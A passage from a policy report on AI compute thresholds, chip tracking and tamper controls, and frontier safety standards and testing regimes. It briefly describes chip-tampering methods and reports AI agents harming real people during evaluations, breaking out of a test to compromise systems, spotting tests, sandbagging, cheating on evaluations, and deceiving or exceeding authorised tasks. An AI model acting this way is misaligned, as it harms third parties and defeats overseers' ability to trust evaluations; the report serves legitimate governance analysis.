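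Larger training runs also improve scores, so neither measurement isolates efficiency. But if the rate of algorithmic progress did double, each year would bring two years' savings, a 36-fold reduction in compute. A model equal to today's 10²⁶-operation one would then fall below the European threshold in less than eight months.

### Distillation and longer thinking

A developer can also keep the compute count low by building on somebody else's model. In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns from the answers of a larger one (the teacher), so it can acquire a skill without repeating the training that produced it in the teacher. If the developer has the teacher's weights, the student can also learn from the probability the teacher assigned to each possible next word, which carries more information than the answer alone. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller open models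 on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1, and the best of them reasoned far better than expected for their size.

The arithmetic shows how little of this a threshold catches. Take a student with 10 billion weights that learns from a trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, its training takes

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² operations.

Generating text needs only about two. If the teacher uses 500 billion weights for each token, writing the trillion tokens takes

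2 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 10²⁴ operations.

Even if a regulator counted the teacher's work toward the student's total, the result would be roughly a tenth of the European threshold. The student's total omits the compute used to train the teacher, which made the student's skill possible. New York's legislature had noticed this, and the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distilling them cost more than $5 million.

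Distillation is one of four loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos identify, according to Ansari. A developer can also fine-tune an existing model, using too little compute to count. It can train a model below the threshold and enlarge it afterwards. Or it can shift compute from training to use, by having a finished model generate more reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers and keep the best one.

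That last loophole weakens training thresholds more than it weakens chip controls, because the extra reasoning still requires chips, and anyone short of them can't do much of it. Someone with a few dozen smuggled H100s could run a frontier model, but not a thousand copies of it working on hard problems all day.

### The case that the frontier stays compute-heavy

Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the most capable models may still take the most compute, as Sastry and colleagues expect. Better algorithms let more developers afford a given capability, but they also let each developer achieve more with the compute it already has. The largest developers therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Regulators who watch these developers get some time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes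 cheap.

The first half of this fits Kaplan's account better than it might seem. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers use it to run the experiments that produce better algorithms. So the leading companies can remain the largest owners or renters of chips even when their final training runs are modest. If so, a threshold on a developer's total compute would identify frontier companies more reliably than a threshold on a single training run. The revenue tests in the state laws are a crude step in that direction.

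It is less clear how much warning regulators get. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would match the leader's current model about 15 months later through better algorithms alone. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about three to seven months. Their training runs may have used more than a tenth of the leaders' compute, or distillation and copied ideas may have made up the difference. Either way, a government that planned its defences around a 15-month delay would probably be late.

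Two aims would require regulators to move the compute threshold in opposite directions. To keep singling out the few most advanced developers, they have to raise it as training runs grow, and Ansari notes that Erben and colleagues want the EU to move to 10²⁶ for this reason. To catch every model that can help to make a pathogen, they would have to cut it to a sixth each year, until it covered university laboratories and small companies. A threshold can achieve the first aim, but it would soon stop being useful for the second, because nearly every developer would be above it and regulators would have to test the models themselves.

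### How a chip could report on its use

A threshold also depends on someone counting compute honestly. Hardware-enabled mechanisms, of which there are five main kinds, can report, prove or limit how a chip is used. They might reduce the need to trust that count and help officials find smuggled chips.

**Location checks** rely on the speed of light, which is about 300 kilometres per millisecond:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
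2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and sends it back.
3. The server times the round trip. If it took *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 150*t* kilometres away.

Suppose a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 10 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away and from which an answer would take at least 17 milliseconds. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem nearer. Using several servers narrows the area where the chip could be. Brass and Aarne, whom Ansari cites, think a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

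Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, citing figures from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that it took from another news site. That is usually enough to establish whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring Malaysian data centres holds it. Location checks also do not identify who is using the chip, so a Chinese company renting an H100 in Malaysia would pass every check.

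**Attestation** lets a chip prove what software it is running. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the built-in code that controls it, carries the manufacturer's signature, then signs a report on its configuration. Cloud customers already use this to check that nobody has tampered with a rented machine. A developer might one day use it to prove to a regulator that a training run stayed below a threshold or included a particular safety test, without handing over the model. Frontier training runs use thousands of chips, however, and in the systems Ansari reviewed, the protection did not yet extend to work shared among several chips.

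**Usage metering** would count operations on the chip itself. H100s already have counters that engineers use to find faults. Regulators could use them too, but the chip's owner can access them through the firmware. Petrie has designed a more secure system that spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use less than 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or half a percent. It is harder to add up the counts from thousands of chips and determine which operations belonged to the same model.

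**Expiring licences** build on metering. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. A regulator or manufacturer renews the allowance by sending a signed licence. If no licence arrives before the allowance runs out, the block stops working and disables part of the chip. In a milder version, the chip slows to 1 percent of its normal speed. A diverted chip would then stop being useful weeks or months after it disappeared, even if nobody found it.

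**Limits on linking chips** would let a buyer connect a fixed group of chips at full speed but restrict traffic outside the group, in one proposal to less than 1 gigabyte per second. The chips could then serve a model to customers but not join a huge training run. For a model with 10 billion weights stored in two bytes each, exchanging a full set of updates means moving 20 gigabytes, which takes about 0.02 seconds over an H100's own links and 20 seconds over the restricted one. Chips that had to exchange updates after every training step would spend most of their time waiting. But newer methods let separate groups of chips train for hundreds of steps between exchanges, and one exchange every 500 steps adds an average of only 0.04 seconds per step. Startups have already trained models of about this size across continents over ordinary internet connections, so this kind of limit may be obsolete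 before anyone can build it.

### What is ready

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The list goes beyond chips and includes inspections, customer checks and export controls themselves. These are the ratings that matter most here:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Deployable now |
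| Power monitoring | Deployable now, for coarse detection |
| Inspections of data centres | Deployable now |
| Location checks by signal delay | Near-term in software; research needed to resist tampering |
| Attestation of AI workloads | Research needed |
| Usage metering on the chip | Research needed |
| Expiring licences and off-switches | Research needed for adversarial use |
| Limits on linking, built into chips | Speculative |
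| Training runs that several governments must approve | Speculative |

Nearly everything in the first group requires a cooperative owner or at least access to the building. For example, software that reads a cloud company's data has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but no one has systematically tried to fool it. The mechanisms that could hold an unwilling state to a treaty are the least mature. Ansari worries that the concentration of chipmaking, which makes these mechanisms possible, may not last until they are finished.

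Ansari alone assigned the ratings, based on a reading of the published literature, and took the more cautious view wherever sources disagreed. New company products can make the ratings outdated. Nvidia introduced a location tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025, and it covered more than 100,000 chips by the end of November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool combines signal delay with server data.

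On 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out its chips would have to use the tool. It gave no starting date. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the records feed into audits by BIS. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia supports the signed reports only on its two newest generations of chips, so they aren't available for the A100s and H100s that smugglers have been moving for years.

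### The Chip Security Act

A group of American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks a legal requirement, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Within a year of becoming law, that version would make the Commerce Department require covered chips sent abroad to have a security mechanism that allows "reliable verification" that nobody has diverted them.

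The department could choose the mechanism, and the options differ a lot. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals from the chip. The last is the toughest. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the committee's text refers to "periodic" audits but doesn't say they must be unannounced. An owner might therefore borrow chips for the day of the visit or move others out. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors have long made visits at short notice.

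The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor and trained physicist, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do what the bill requires. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account. But within three weeks of his interview, it made its own tool compulsory for many foreign customers, which makes his account easier to believe.

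The bill's prospects improved sharply in early December. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for it and related chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval needed to attach three of them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Another of the chip bills would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.

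The Chip Security Act is not yet law, and congressional leaders could still change the text. At a hearing that same day, Jensen Huang acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He appeared as Nvidia's chief executive despite his resignation in November. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect.

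### Tampering, surveillance and time

Anyone who holds a chip can take their time attacking it. Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a common method in *Part II* of a study of controls built into chips. The attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks the firmware's signature. A chip without protection against this accepts the replacement, which can leave out a licence requirement written into the original firmware. An attacker who extracts the chip's secret key could also defeat a location check by having a cheap device in Singapore answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

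Petrie and Aarne propose a separate processor, housed in a sealed enclosure, that monitors the AI chip and applies the rules. How strong the seal must be depends on its purpose. For a treaty, the enclosure only needs to show signs of tampering, because inspectors would notice if a country had opened thousands of them. Ansari takes the same view and compares this to nuclear inspection, which aims to detect cheating rather than prevent it entirely. This works only where inspectors can see the chips. Nobody will inspect a smuggled chip, so its enclosure would have to destroy the chip when someone opened it. Such an enclosure is harder to build and riskier for honest owners.

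Buyers fear that spies could exploit a mechanism that reports to the US government or accepts its commands. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to ask whether the H20 had a backdoor, citing American proposals to track chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had none, and its chief security officer compared mandatory kill switches to the Clipper chip. The comparison is fair for licences and off-switches, because someone has to hold the keys, but weaker for a location check, which doesn't expose what the chip is calculating. Either kind of control gives foreign customers another reason to consider Huawei's chips.

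Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design of the monitoring processor, so that anyone can search it for backdoors, and requiring several parties to approve any change to its rules. Publication would at least avoid the mistake of keeping the design secret, as happened with the GSM and TETRA ciphers. Shared approval is more doubtful, because governments that distrust each other would have to agree on who holds the keys, and if they could agree on that, they might need the hardware less.

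The most serious objection may be how long the controls would take to work. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to their leading designs. Older chips would then stay useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, one that takes 10²⁶ operations at the start would take about 1.3 × 10²³ after 3.7 years. The mechanisms could still constrain whoever was then at the frontier, but today's frontier capabilities would long since have been attainable without the controlled chips. Firmware updates and add-on parts would arrive sooner but be easier to defeat.

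### The thresholds and mechanisms against the four tests

Training-compute thresholds apply to American companies at home, which export rules do not cover. They have no force outside the jurisdiction that sets them, so a foreign developer with no business in California or Europe can ignore them. Controls built into chips would go with the hardware to any country, including those that object, but they would not cover chips already sold or chips made by Huawei. The Chip Security Act would require these controls only on exported chips, so, like export rules, it would leave out domestic developers.

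Training compute was probably never more than a rough measure of danger, and it has become a worse one. It misses the capability that models gain from distillation and long thinking, and according to Kaplan it now misses some of the most capable models altogether. A location check verifies something precise, the country a chip is in, but that has little to do with what the chip is doing. Attestation could come much closer to the danger by proving that a developer had run a particular test on a particular model. People would first have to write that test and agree on what counts as passing it, so the most precise form of compute control depends on a standard.

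Regulators rely mostly on developers' own reports to enforce the thresholds. California can fine an offender up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company large enough to face the full duties, so fear of bad publicity will probably deter violations more than the fine. Location checks are an improvement over having inspectors count chips by hand, and a chip that stops responding is a sign that something may be wrong. But the first large location-check scheme is Nvidia's, and Nvidia profits from the sales it is supposed to police.

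The thresholds in the laws will need continual review. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, whereas the European Commission may change its 10²⁵ threshold but has no formula or timetable for doing so. By contrast, a mechanism built into a chip, and any mistake in it, lasts as long as the chip, because a software update can't replace a broken cipher in silicon. The A5/2 cipher built into phones took a long time to replace.

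## Writing safety standards for frontier AI, 2019 to 2026

A chip can prove that a developer ran a safety test only if someone has already written the test. In 2019, Cihon found that the leading AI laboratories were largely absent from the committees that might have written one. Standards bodies have now published about 300 AI standards, according to Tech Policy Press' *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid*, although it is hard to tell how widely companies have adopted them. The best-known standards describe how an organisation should manage AI but do not limit a model's capabilities.

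### Standards for managing AI

ISO and the IEC published their main AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. An organisation that wants a certificate must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, and assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people. It must also choose safeguards from a list of 38, explain why it left any out, and audit itself regularly. An outside auditor then checks that it does all this.

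The auditor checks a process, so a developer could find that its model can break into company networks, record the finding, have its managers accept the risk, and keep the certificate.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and comes with no certification. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A 2024 supplement on generative AI lists 12 risks, including help with making weapons. But each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate, so two companies could follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

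Another problem is that existing risk-management standards were developed for narrow AI systems, before frontier models existed, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out. Management standards start from an organisation's own objectives, whereas frontier developers' published safety frameworks start from particular dangerous capabilities. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) observes that newer proposals borrow from both approaches, often without explaining how the two relate.

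### Europe's late standards and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. Progress on the two sets of rules has been very uneven.

For high-risk systems, the Act relies on harmonised standards. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, took on the work. The committee's chair, Hallensleben (2025), explains in *Generative AI and international standardization* that such standards draw their legitimacy from consensus and from including everyone with a stake, though practice falls short of this. Reaching consensus is also slow. The standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline, according to the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone in Just Security's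 *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*.

The committee of volunteers and company experts writing the standards was late, so in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

For general-purpose models, the Commission used a faster method. It appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. The chapter on safety and security applies to models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer that signs this chapter agrees to:

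1. Write a safety and security framework and keep it "state-of-the-art", which METR (2025) quotes the Code as defining to mean going "beyond best practice".
2. Assess at least four risks for every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
3. Define levels of risk in advance, and go ahead with development or release only if it judges the risk acceptable.
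4. Protect users from the model and the model's weights from thieves.
5. Bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluators can be found.
6. Send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The eighth of the chapter's ten commitments makes the board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance that all this works. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests that internal auditors could provide that assurance.

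Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty. No Chinese developer was on the list that the Commission published in August 2025. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way. Signing helps a company show compliance but doesn't create the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

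The Code comes much closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to constraining a capability, because it names the dangers and requires a decision about each. But it lets each developer decide what level of capability is unacceptable. Two signatories could test equally strong models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks, set different limits, and both comply.

### China's TC260

In China, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, writes the main AI safety standards. Its February 2024 basic security requirements for generative AI services include numerical testing requirements, which the European Code lacks. A company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and when it samples 1,000 of them, at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5 percent of a separate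 set of harmless questions. Companies use these tests to prepare the safety assessment they file before offering a service to the public.

The numbers mostly don't measure the dangers at issue here. TC260 lists 31 risks, many of them about political content, discrimination and infringement of people's rights. A model could get full marks and still be able to take over a power company's network, because the tests score what it is willing to write rather than what it can do. But the document shows that a standards body can set a pass mark for a language model, and a second threshold to stop companies from passing with a model that refuses everything.

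The second edition of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, covers more extreme dangers, including weapons knowledge and the loss of human control. It offers principles and countermeasures but sets no pass marks. Outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades developers on safety, thought Chinese companies had stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some measures. They attributed this to binding rules on labelling and incident reporting, together with voluntary national standards. However, no Chinese company ranked in the index's top three overall.

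### An American centre with three names

The US government founded the AI Safety Institute at NIST in late 2023 to test models and write guidance. In June 2025 it renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it towards national security and voluntary standards. By October 2026 the name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in its writing. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a NIST bulletin, for example, covers discussions among more than 400 participants about how to respond to AI accidents and attacks. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has kept its name.

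The centre's leadership has been unstable too. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported in the summer of 2026 that the centre's head, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. Meanwhile, staff kept producing drafts, including NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments by March 2026 on how to run and report tests that a computer can score.

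The next draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out on 24 November and is open for comment until 22 February. Uplift is the extra success people have at a task when a model helps them. It measures the danger more directly than a benchmark score does, because a model that answers exam questions about viruses may not help a novice in a laboratory.

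Measuring uplift usually means giving one group of volunteers the model and another group only ordinary tools such as a search engine. If 10 percent succeed without the model and 20 percent with it, a study needs about 200 volunteers in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Researchers also can't ask volunteers to make a real pathogen, so they have to choose a harmless substitute and argue that it is similar enough.

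The strongest American testing scheme is outside NIST. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed national security officials to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. A model that reaches the secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government asks participating developers for access to such a model for up to 30 days before they first release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A voluntary testing framework followed in August, but the government has not published it.

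Keeping the tests secret prevents developers from training models to pass them. But the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from AI developers, assess the models, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. The NSA's record with Dual EC shows why independent assessment would matter.

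### British practices for the training stage

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, has probably tested more frontier models than any other public body outside the United States. A month before AISI was founded, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which listed recommended practices and encouraged companies to publish their own policies. Ten other countries have since set up similar institutes. Their international network includes the United States and the EU but not China. It completed its first joint guidance on testing in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

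On 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the practices and controls that AISI considers most urgently needed. The paper is mainly about risks that now appear while a model is still in development. AISI isn't asking for the practices to be mandatory, but it hopes that formal standards can later build on them.

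The change of emphasis matters because most earlier rules assumed that danger begins with release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it. The European Code and the state laws in California and New York require plans for internal use, so the gap in the written rules is smaller than it was in 2023.

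### Drafting a clause for cyber capability

None of these texts gives an inspector a published number that a frontier model must not exceed for cyberattacks. A clause that did might read as follows, with figures that are only illustrative:

1. Test: The developer shall run the model against 20 unpublished simulated company networks, ten times each, before staff use it in their work and again before release.
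2. Effort: Testers shall use a version of the model that does not refuse, give it the best available tools, and keep doubling its computing budget until a doubling raises the success rate by less than five percentage points.
3. Limit: The model is over the limit if it takes full control of two or more networks without human help.
4. Safeguard: The developer shall offer a model over the limit only to verified defenders until an outside team has spent 500 hours trying, and failing, to get prohibited help from it.
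5. Check: An assessor whom the developer does not choose shall supply five of the networks, repeat a sample of the runs and report to the regulator.

Most of the clause's elements already appear in companies' own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these policies include capability thresholds, promises not to underestimate a model in testing, and conditions for halting development or release. Under the clause, the developer would no longer set the figures, and each of the clause's five parts would then cause problems.

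### Why each part is hard

Safety tests become less useful as models improve. The AI Security Institute built simulated networks to test models on multi-step attacks, and reported that by spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to get all the way through one. The length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone has been doubling every few months. Every model may be able to get through next year the same networks that separate safe models from dangerous ones this year, so someone has to keep building new networks and keep them secret.

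Testing can also do harm. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation because real attackers have it, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned the evaluations. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts a similar accident, in which models with reduced safeguards broke out of a test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A clause that requires testers to remove refusals therefore also needs a standard for the testing laboratory.

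The effort rule can end a test too early. If a model fails with $100 of computing per attempt and again with $200, the test stops, even if the model would succeed with $1,000. AISI has found that raising the cap on computing changes both the measured ability and how fast the frontier seems to move. A better rule would start from what a serious attacker would spend, but testing would then cost more. At $100 per attempt, 200 attempts cost $20,000. After six doublings of the amount per attempt, they cost $1.28 million.

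Rare successes are also easy to miss. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, the chance of no success in 200 attempts is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82 percent. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

The worst problem is that a model may recognise the test, and money doesn't solve it. An agent that AISI put in a sealed test environment worked out the institute's name, the identity of a human operator and part of the institute's research history, despite countermeasures. A model that knows it is being tested might hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would elsewhere. In October 2026, the institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that it had replayed a scenario in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often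 said they were being tested, so the institute can't tell from the replay whether they are safer or better at spotting tests.

Models can also inflate their scores. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that finds the answer without carrying out the attack looks more capable than it is. Evaluators have to check how the agent reached its result as well as whether it succeeded, which takes time and judgement that are hard to specify in a standard.

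The limit depends on what attackers already have. In AISI's tests, recent open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Once an open model is over the limit, holding back an equally capable closed model achieves little and may deprive defenders of it. But if the limit rises whenever an open model passes it, it no longer limits danger and only reflects what is already openly available. This problem has no purely technical answer because someone has to decide how much risk to accept, and a working group of engineers is not an obvious choice to make that decision.

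The safeguard must hold against people who keep trying. If a filter blocks 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts gets through is 95 percent, so the safeguard must also include a way to detect and ban repeat offenders. AISI has developed an automated technique that finds prompts that bypass even the best-defended systems. Users can remove any filter from a model with open weights, so the sample clause would in practice forbid the open release of any model over the limit, and its drafters ought to say this openly.

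Checking whether companies meet safety standards requires access, but AISI relies on goodwill because it has no legal power to make companies share models, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for independent auditors who review confidential information and publish their conclusions, as auditors do in other industries. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* goes further, recommending assessors who work continuously, have employee-like access to a company's staff, systems and documents, and report at least quarterly. Chief executives of frontier companies have committed to hosting such assessments. Assessors working inside a company could see whether testers made a serious effort, which outsiders who only send prompts to a finished model cannot.

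### Do standards change what developers do?

The clearest recent case involves a company's own standard. On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. According to the Journal, it showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

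Shelving a finished model is expensive, so OpenAI's decision to do it shows better than any published promise that a written standard can stop a release even when no regulator requires it. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and interpreted the results. Outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether a competitor would have released it. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

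On the day of the report, OpenAI also published early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce a safety case before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI admits that these arguments can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

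Evidence from the whole industry is less encouraging. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers at between 8 and 34 percent. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use would score 54 percent, three times the median. Many commitments were too vague for a reader to determine whether the company had kept them. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute also found that companies' practices fell below the bar set by the European Code, months after most of the leading companies had signed it.

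The low scores don't prove that standards have no effect, since the same companies might have done even less without them. Almost no one has made that comparison. A NIST report sketches how one might evaluate whether an AI standard achieves its goals, a question people have rarely asked about published standards.

### Cofone's argument

Cofone thinks the delays have already moved power to the companies. A law states a general requirement, such as adequate human oversight, and leaves the details to technical standards. When the standards don't arrive, each provider has to decide what the requirement means and document its answer. The first courts and regulators to deal with a failure will have only that documentation to look at, so they will judge providers by criteria the providers wrote themselves.

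His examples come from several countries. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of benefit fraud, and no published standard for acceptable errors forced it to stop. American employers who use AI in hiring are still subject to federal guidelines written in 1978 for paper-and-pencil tests. Canada's AI bill died in 2025 after critics complained that they couldn't evaluate a law whose rules did not yet exist.

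Cofone blames underfunded standards bodies, companies that prefer loose wording, and a gap between two professions. Engineers think about how systems fail, lawyers think about who is responsible, and few people can do both. He wants the two professions to draft rules together from the start. He tests a rule by asking whether a regulator can use it to judge a provider against something other than the provider's own choices.

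In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend California's law, which lets frontier companies design their own safety practices. They argue that the companies have much of the expertise and that rules written too early may lock in bad methods. Under this approach, government bodies verify the companies' claims, and the evidence informs later rules. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

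This is a good reason not to fix every detail in a statute, but it doesn't fully answer Cofone. A verifier needs a claim precise enough to be proven false. If a framework promises only "appropriate" safeguards, the government can confirm only that the company has some. The vague commitments in the twelve frameworks suggest that many companies have not yet written anything that others could verify.

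Another reply accepts that companies will do much of the writing but sets conditions. At the G7 summit in June 2026, AI executives offered governments a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting if governments and civil society are represented and the results are binding. Companies also wrote most of the mobile phone standards, but rivals in 3GPP had opposing interests and criticized each other's proposals. AI developers may share an interest in a lenient test, so standards written by companies need outside critics more in AI than they did in telephony.

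Cofone's main examples are hiring, benefits and other high-risk uses, not frontier capabilities. His argument applies at least as well to the European Code, under which the developer defines the risk levels. It applies less to the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, in which a company held itself to its own measure and lost a product as a result.

### The safety standards against the four tests

Europe's rules have the widest reach, because the AI Act covers every developer that puts a model on the EU market, whether or not it signs the Code. TC260's tests matter for services offered to the public in China. The American and British schemes are voluntary, although most of the leading developers have taken part so far. None of these rules or schemes stops a developer outside these markets from publishing model weights that people everywhere can download.

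Standards can be more precise than chip rules because they can specify an ability, such as taking over a network, but nobody has yet used this advantage. The Code lets developers set the limit, the American cyber threshold is secret, and TC260 has published pass marks mainly for content.

Enforcement is the weakest point. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but to impose one, an official must first show that a developer's judgement of its own risk was unreasonable. A fixed limit would make fines much easier to impose. The planned industry authority might check compliance where governments can't, if companies give it real access.

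AI safety tests are easier to replace than telephony standards. GEA-1 stayed in phones for years after its ban, but an AI test consists of a document and a set of simulated networks, so its developers can replace it in weeks. They will have to, because models pass the current tests so quickly. The institutions are harder to replace. CAISSI has had three names in three years, and experienced evaluators who leave take with them much of the knowledge that the drafts don't record.

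## Who would enforce a frontier AI standard: proposals of 2024 to 2026

The US testing centre at NIST can draft an evaluation but can't punish a developer that ignores it. Somebody needs that power if a safety standard is to constrain reluctant companies, because the developer pays for the testing while other people get most of the benefit. Proposals since 2024 have suggested giving that power to AI companies acting together, to governments, or to those who control the supply of chips.

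### How an essay became an industry plan

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called on the United States to create a standards body for frontier AI. The body would score models on a set of benchmarks and treat those above certain thresholds as frontier models. At first, developers would submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, foreign or domestic and with open or closed weights, would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. The federal government would oversee the body, and industry would provide most of its funding. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

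Thresholds based on test scores would cover a capable model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which the compute thresholds in state law can miss. But Hassabis wants the body to keep updating its thresholds as AI improves, and he would exempt every model below them. A model that counts as frontier today could be exempt a year later, even if it is just as able to attack a network.

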